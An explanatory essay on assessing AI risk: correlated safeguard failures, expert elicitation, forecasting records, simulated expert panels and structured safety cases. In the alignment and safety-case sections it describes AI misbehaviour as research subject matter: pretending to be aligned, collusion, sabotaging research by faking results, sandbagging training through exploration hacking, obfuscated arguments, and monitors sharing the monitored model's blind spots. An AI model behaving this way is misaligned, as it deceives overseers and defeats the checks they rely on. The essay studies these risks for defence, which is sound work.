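Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. They may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and monitor its actions, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that techniques that always fail together protect no better than one of them alone.

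Even a small overlap can make a joint failure much more likely. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. Now suppose one shared cause, such as a stolen password that lets an attacker switch everything off, accounts for two of the ten percentage points that each safeguard misses. That cause alone makes all three miss 2% of dangerous actions. In the other 98% of cases, each safeguard misses about 8.2%, and all three miss about 0.05% of the time. The total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent safeguards.

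A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The possibility of such failures changes which improvements are worth making.

| Safeguards | Dangerous actions that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% | 0.10% |
| The same three, with 2 of each 10 points from a shared cause | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth that misses only 5%, but 2 of the 5 points come from the same cause | 2.00% |
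| Add instead a fourth that misses 50% but is independent of the others | 1.03% |
| Add nothing, but halve the shared cause to 1 point, with each still missing 10% | 1.07% |

A poor safeguard that fails for different reasons adds far more protection here than an excellent one with the same weakness. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions.

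The link also affects what a company should conclude from a failure. If the safeguards were independent, the third would still have a 10% chance of missing after the other two had missed. With the shared cause, a miss by one safeguard raises the chance that a second also misses to about 27%, and if two miss, the third will miss about 77% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as for the candidate who passes one stage after another. A Bayesian network can make such updates automatically, but only if its builders included the shared cause.

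Each safeguard misses 10% of attacks with or without the shared cause, so testing can reveal the problem only if it covers them together. In 1,000 attacks, about one would get past three independent safeguards, compared with about 20 if they have the shared cause. But the test has to allow the shared cause to operate. A team that tests on a secure network, for example, won't find out what happens when someone steals the password.

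For AI, the shared cause of failures may be training. If a company uses one copy of a model to do a job and another to monitor it, both could have the same blind spot. Google's misapplied penalty is a real example of linked failures, since signs of cheating became more common just as the written reasoning that a monitor might read became less informative.

Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote, on the assumption that the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every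 version on a million test inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Having several versions still helped, because in most cases where any program failed, only one did. The experiment refuted only the multiplication of failure rates as if failures were independent.

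Programs from 1986 are very different from neural networks, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over, but the reason for the shared failures probably does. Some problems are hard for everyone who attempts them. AI companies also train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so their models have more in common than the students' programs did.

Nobody has run an equivalent of this experiment on the main techniques for aligning AI. Dung and Mai instead reasoned through seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

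- the technique costs too much for developers to use it;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- the model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

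Their table gives the following counts.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
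| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest to use with current models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer who combines all three may therefore gain much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but one is high cost, so developers may never use these techniques. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both could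 still fail if a model generalises dangerously from its training, as could every other technique in the table except Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. More importantly, the table shows that two techniques could fail in the same condition, but not how likely the condition is or how often both would fail in it, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. It still gives a developer reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar training methods. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and testing, which they consider promising as additional layers because these differ so much from training methods.

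### Risks that nobody listed

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. This is more of a problem for a general-purpose AI, which people use in situations its developers never imagined, than for a machine with known parts and a fixed purpose. A critic can object that no risk model for such an AI will be complete, and that the model's estimate of the total risk will be too low by an unknown amount.

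Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, accept much of this but add that even the scenarios people have listed are hard to model well. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which they think is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others. Modelling the links between inputs takes a lot of work, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

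They suggest treating the output of many current models as a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help people compare safeguards or find the most important pathways, but it can't show that a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound.

A claim of improved odds can hold even if the risk model omits some scenarios, depending on how developers state it. Suppose the modelled scenarios carry a 1% risk, which a safeguard cuts to 0.5%, and the omitted scenarios add another 4%, which the safeguard doesn't affect. The total risk then falls from 5% to 4.5%. It is correct to say that the safeguard cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but wrong to say that it "halves the risk", because it removes only a tenth of the total. If the safeguard also raised the risk from the omitted scenarios by more than half a percentage point, for example by teaching an AI system to hide its misbehaviour,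 the total risk would rise.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Two models might produce very different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks but rank two safeguards in the same order of usefulness, and for many decisions the ranking is enough. If the rankings differ too, the assumptions that separate the models are the ones to investigate.

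Agreement between risk models is weaker evidence if the models share a flaw. Teams that consult the same experts and use the same benchmarks are likely to overlook the same scenarios, and averaging their results won't reveal the omission. Adding a model from a team with a different background may help more than adding several from the same community, even if that model is cruder.

Researchers can also test parts of a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. In an uplift study, for example, they give novices access to an AI and measure how much better the novices do at a hacking challenge. If the builders of the risk model assumed a much smaller improvement, they know which input to correct. Such tests can help fix errors in the scenarios already listed but are unlikely to reveal missing ones.

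To deal with scenarios that appear later, workshop participants wanted the builders of each risk model to record every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They generally agreed that new evidence should prompt revisions, rather than a fixed schedule alone. Jackson and colleagues give the examples of a much more capable AI, a new kind of attack and the failure of a recorded assumption. The SaferAI results for the best systems of October 2025 would already need revising. Workshop participants worried that risk modelling and AI testing both have too few resources to keep up.

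## Expert judgement as a source of probabilities

Many inputs to a risk model have no data behind them. Nobody can count how often attackers succeed with an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so risk modellers ask specialists for a probability. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining these estimates. It is partly meant to stop the most senior or confident specialist from swaying the others.

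### How to question a panel

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Every expert reads the same briefing and, working alone, writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments without names. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the summary is anonymous, the experts judge each argument without being swayed by its author's reputation. But answers can also converge because people drift towards the middle of the group, and readers can't tell from the final figures whether this happened.

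In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first investigates the question alone and gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. An expert might answer 20%, with a range from 10% to 40% and 80% confidence in the range. The experts then see and discuss each other's answers. Each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates.

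Delphi and IDEA panels often give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's method, from 1991, instead weights experts by their answers to test questions that the organisers know the answers to but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

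Cooke's method measures the departure from this pattern as

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i and pᵢ is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%). The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If the true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four bands, the score is about 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, it is about 0.00014, because half of them lie outside ranges that should have held nine in ten. The method then multiplies calibration by an information score that rewards narrow ranges, and it can exclude experts whose calibration is below a cutoff. Without a cutoff, and even if narrow ranges tripled the second expert's information score, the first expert would still count about 1,500 times as much.

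Jonathan Bamber and others used Cooke's method in 2019 to ask 22 specialists how much the polar ice sheets would raise sea levels. Ice researchers can draw test questions from past measurements. There are no past AI catastrophes, so a similar study of AI risk would have to use test questions about something else, such as AI progress. That would help only if people who forecast AI progress well also forecast catastrophe well.

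### Fifty questions for one kind of attack

The SaferAI risk models of cyberattacks show how much work an elicitation takes. Murray and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol for one of their nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals encrypt or steal its data and demand payment. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For each of the scenario's ten risk factors, such as the number of attackers, the experts had to imagine five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could complete.

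That made 50 estimates per expert. Each expert had to supply 400 numbers, four for each estimate in each of two rounds, along with written reasons. Between the rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Murray and colleagues say that such a process takes weeks or months, even though they saved effort by not asking about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. For comparison, a US assessment of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

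Even careful experts can lose track in an exercise of this length. One of the nine gave an estimate a third as large as the baseline, which would mean that help from AI made attackers worse. That expert had probably overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five capability levels of one factor. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' knowledge. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts evidently treated disagreement as a reason for doubt much more than others did. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group may have been wrong.

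### Pricing a safeguard

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the clearest example of experts putting a figure on the value of AI safeguards. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They gave one estimate with no special assumptions, then others assuming that AI had reached certain abilities. For some of these abilities, they also estimated the chance with safeguards in place.

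| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the risk in the last two rows by 0.85 percentage points, which is about two-thirds of the total risk and nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. An improved-odds claim requires this kind of comparison between the risk with and without safeguards.

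But the experts estimated the combined effect of several measures. They assumed that the most advanced models were proprietary, that companies had protected them against jailbreaks, and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. A company that only improves its own filters can't claim the whole reduction. The medians also don't show how closely individual experts agreed about the size of the reduction. One expert might put the baseline at 0.01% and another at 1%, but both might expect safeguards to remove most of the added risk. Their agreement about the change would then be more useful than either baseline estimate.

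Most of the experts had thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. Yet when the institute later asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a slightly broader event, the median was again 0.3%. The two panels had different mixes of people, so the result does not show that any individual was inconsistent. Still, people may judge a capability more dangerous when it is hypothetical than when models have it and no epidemic has followed.

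That later survey also included a forecast that researchers could check. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group had internet access only, and the other also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

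Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts in a subject will best predict how AI changes it. Forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would improve and overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the lab. An estimate of biological risk depends on both judgements, so correcting only one could make the estimate less accurate.

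After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and estimates of the risk given hypothetical results of a future trial were much closer together than before. The respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of these changes.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

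An earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested whether argument alone could bring people closer to agreement. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear war forecast threats to humanity. They first worked individually, then exchanged arguments in teams, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

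The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants predicted what the others would say, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. This rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, in the hope that people who understand those opinions well will also make better forecasts.

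According to Hadshar and the institute's write-up of the AI results, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers report that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they risked no embarrassing feedback. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts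 for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

There are less damning explanations. Several participants said in comments on the announcement that they had argued in written threads, where a reply could take more than a week, and that a conversation might have worked better. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts may also not have been typical of their field, since they had signed up for months of unpaid or modestly paid debate about existential risk. 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

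Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, though the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Even when everyone assumed the same technology, the experts' figure was six times as high. Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after such AI arrived. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves, while others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

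The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk, but this may be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well. They are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their success may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into the risk.

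The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes, whose median estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This seems more useful than averaging the two estimates, because the result, about 10%, would describe nobody's view.

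Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect on the participants could matter.

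People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what to do. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 between ways of reducing existential risk, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### Checking the forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI systems' results on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the question was about winning a gold medal. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

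| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast these four outcomes better than the superforecasters did, but by much less than multiplying each column suggests. Multiplying gives the four outcomes a joint chance of about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts. This treats the outcomes as independent, but faster progress in AI raises all the scores together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

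Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen cost more than they expected, and there was less carbon capture. Individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend.

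More recent forecasts went wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts missed by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

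Todd, who writes about AI, reports his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the experts and superforecasters on the same panel predicted lower scores, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks one mistake was expecting progress to fall halfway back to its older, slower trend.

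Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents were fairly close on several other tests, though their forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the test of hacking skill used in the SaferAI models. Most also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Forecasts of AI can therefore be good a year ahead, but Todd's panel gave a very different impression of AI's progress in mathematics from Epoch AI's.

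### From progress to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The tournament data therefore don't support the inference that AI experts, who were less wrong about progress, are also more likely to be right about extinction.

Forecasting test scores and forecasting catastrophes also require different skills. Someone can forecast a test score by extending the trend in past scores and adjusting it for new methods. To forecast a catastrophe, they also have to judge whether developers will notice dangerous behaviour, how much power people will give AI systems and whether defences will hold. The Active Site trial is a small example of how forecasters can predict the technology correctly and still misjudge its consequences.

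Waiting for the outcome won't settle which forecast of extinction was better, as it can for forecasts of test scores. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without an AI-caused extinction. A forecaster who said 0.38% gave that outcome a 99.62% chance, and one who said 3% gave it a 97% chance. The outcome would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. It would take about 112 such independent outcomes to reach 20 to 1, and we can observe only one.

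Superforecasters' record on AI progress can still help correct their estimates of extinction by 2100. If they underestimated how soon powerful AI would arrive, those estimates should probably rise, because they gave a figure more than four times as high on the assumption that general AI arrives by 2070. We can't tell from this record whether they were right about what happens after it arrives.

### Panels of simulated experts

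Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing their members with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave copies of a model five roles, such as malware specialist or threat analyst, and had them go through Delphi rounds facilitated by another copy. Such a panel can answer hundreds of questions quickly and answer them again whenever the evidence changes.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, estimates from two leading models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations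 fell sharply, and on two of the three benchmarks they turned negative. The panels were therefore using background information about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

This is good evidence that language models can estimate benchmark scores, but a missing score among many similar ones is much easier to estimate than the number of criminals who will take up a new tool. For that sort of question, the only available check is agreement with human experts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier SaferAI study of malware, in which two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. One model's panel came within 5 points of the first human panel. In the ransomware study, their panels, like SaferAI's simulated experts, were close to the humans on probabilities but not on counts. For sea-level rise by 2050 with strong warming, their panels gave about half the human figure.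 Agreement was worst where the humans were least certain, which is where help with risk modelling is most needed.

Inspecting the written reasoning did explain one disagreement, which was over how much money victims would pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures, but the question concerned only victims who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit, one model's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every capability level. With a human panel, they might never have found the misunderstanding, or would have had to reconvene everyone to correct it.

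Giving one model several roles also adds little variety to a simulated panel. In the first round, estimates from two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same role played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the panel exchanged arguments, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore more like one expert than five, and their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models. The panellists' ranges contained the true benchmark result in only 39% to 80% of cases.

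Murray and colleagues had similar trouble with the simulated experts in their cyberattack models, five roles played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their estimates had narrower uncertainty ranges than those of the human experts, particularly for more capable AI. They also sometimes predicted that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less, even though the instructions said it could do all the easier tasks too. One human expert checked the results for implausible values, but a reviewer can't easily tell when the estimates are all plausible but somewhat too low.

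AI models are improving quickly as forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in mid-2026 that the best AI systems would match the best human forecasters within about six months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that the questions resolved so far on the benchmark behind such comparisons are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, which suit AI. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point is sound and also applies to human superforecasters.

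A language model is also trained on much of what human experts have written, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. Jackson and colleagues heard at their workshop that human experts themselves struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data, such as test results or real incidents, to calibrate them against. Elicited probabilities can add judgement to such data, but a larger panel can't make up for its absence.

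## Structured safety cases and the confidence they support

Test results, experiments, risk models and expert estimates each help show whether an AI system is safe, but each covers only part of the question. A safety case combines them in an argument that other people can check step by step. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, explain why other British industries followed. In the 1970s, a government committee concluded that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. A company that has to write a safety case must work out for itself what could go wrong and show what it has done about it.

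### The parts of a safety case

Barrett and colleagues work through part of a safety case for an AI system that might help people carry out new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test a model for attacks nobody has thought of, so this part of the case relies on spotting such attacks in the real world and switching the model off quickly.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that is either true or false | The company will detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days |
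| Subclaim | Supports a claim above it | Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day |
| Argument step | Explains why the subclaims or evidence are enough | Detection, review and shutdown take at most one, five and one days |
| Evidence | Supplies a test result, proof, survey or calculation | The company carried out its emergency procedure successfully in a drill |
| Side-claim | States a condition that the argument step needs | The drill was representative of a real emergency |
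| Defeater | Raises a specific doubt | The company might not follow its own procedure in a real emergency |

Further up the argument, the seven-day limit supports a claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. That step looks weak, because attackers could do a lot of damage in a week. The format makes the step easy to find and object to.

Barrett and colleagues follow a method called Assurance 2.0, in which an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, up to the case's top-level claim. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument to overcome it, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. The last option is difficult in this example because, if the company doubts that its monitoring would spot a new kind of attack within a day, it has to estimate the risk from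 attacks that nobody can yet describe.

People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend giving other people, inside and outside the company, the job of attacking it. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer thought it helped that the team had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

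### A safety case for alignment

Earlier sketches of AI safety cases mostly argued that a model was too weak to do serious harm, or that safeguards would contain it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) attempt the harder task of arguing that a model capable of serious harm won't choose to do it.

They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for research, including on AI safety. The agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results, in ways that people can't detect. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre.

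The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. The hope is that a judge who could never find a flaw alone will recognise it once a debater points it out. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
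3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because the company keeps judging the agent's work by debate and retraining it.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if the agent holds back during training. A debater might never try a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so training can't reward it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the agent isn't passing up much reward, which they don't yet know how to get. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it was probably already playing close to its best. Buhl and colleagues also assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could fall short, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence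 blank.

The second claim is difficult because people can't check superhuman answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an ideal process that would explore every argument and counterargument and have each one judged. This process would take far too many resources to run, but a debate between two good players might reach the same result by following a single line of argument. A dishonest debater could prevent this by making an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable amount of computing time. Buhl and colleagues have a new form of debate in which they hope such arguments will lose.

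The new form depends on stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities fed into the ideal process don't change its answer. They have no evidence of stability yet either. If a question were unstable, their system would return no answer, so instability would make the system less useful but not necessarily less safe.

Biased judges threaten safety more directly than judges who make random mistakes, which should average out over training, because the agent could learn to exploit a consistent bias. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch might not notice.

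The fourth claim holds only where a few bad actions can't do much damage. Buhl and colleagues think it is easy to calculate whether the agent could take enough bad actions for sabotage, but the answer depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, about one run in ten million will have that many. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate. If errors clustered like this, the company would have to rely on its other protections, such as checking each paper with repeated debates.

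Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". In the experiments they review, debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but this benefit had not extended to debaters with little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues also don't expect the most dangerous systems to be used only where a few errors are harmless. The sketch is still useful because it identifies which results would most strengthen the argument. For example, evidence against exploration hacking would support the whole case, while a slightly better error rate would add little if the agent had been holding back.

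### Multiplying confidence

Buhl and colleagues state each claim as true or false, but say that a real case should preferably use probabilities. That would require combining the probabilities of the claims into one for the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, review two simple rules for doing this from earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, which they designed.

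Suppose a claim is true if all of its n subclaims are true, and an assessor has confidence c₁, c₂, … cₙ in them. If the subclaims are independent, the product rule gives

confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The second rule uses doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The chance that at least one subclaim is false can't be more than the sum of the chances that each is false, so

doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

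This sum of doubts holds whether or not the subclaims are independent, which makes it safer but more pessimistic.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on the seven-day argument, using made-up probabilities that work out at 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the model offline. Under the first rule, these multiply to 22%, before allowing for doubt about whether the three steps are enough. Under the second, the doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so that rule can't support any confidence.

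Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take to reach 95%. The fragment has seven components that need a probability: three links from evidence to a subclaim, a side-claim for each link, and one more side-claim for the overall step. If all seven are equally strong, each must have a probability of about 99.3% under either rule (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). They consider this extremely difficult for any of the claims, even with the panels of simulated experts they propose for estimating such probabilities. A whole safety case is much larger, and if it had 100 components, each would need a probability of about 99.95%.

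These rules can also lower the calculated confidence when an argument improves, for example when a developer splits one vague claim into five precise ones and admits a little doubt about each. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They found that confidence in the top claim always came out very low and depended little on how the argument was built.

### Different reasons for having several subclaims

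Their new method starts from the ways a claim could be false, which they call concerns. The assessor estimates how much of the total concern each subclaim removes and how far the subclaims overlap. The right formula depends on why the argument has several subclaims. The table shows the result of each formula for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relation between the subclaims | How to combine them | Result |
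|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent methods support the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Contained: one subclaim removes every concern that the others remove | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate set of circumstances | Average them, weighted by each set's share of the concern (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| Cumulative: each step relies on the earlier ones | Multiply, using confidence in each step given the earlier ones (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
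| The old product rule | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| The old sum of doubts | Add the doubts and subtract from 100% | 55% |

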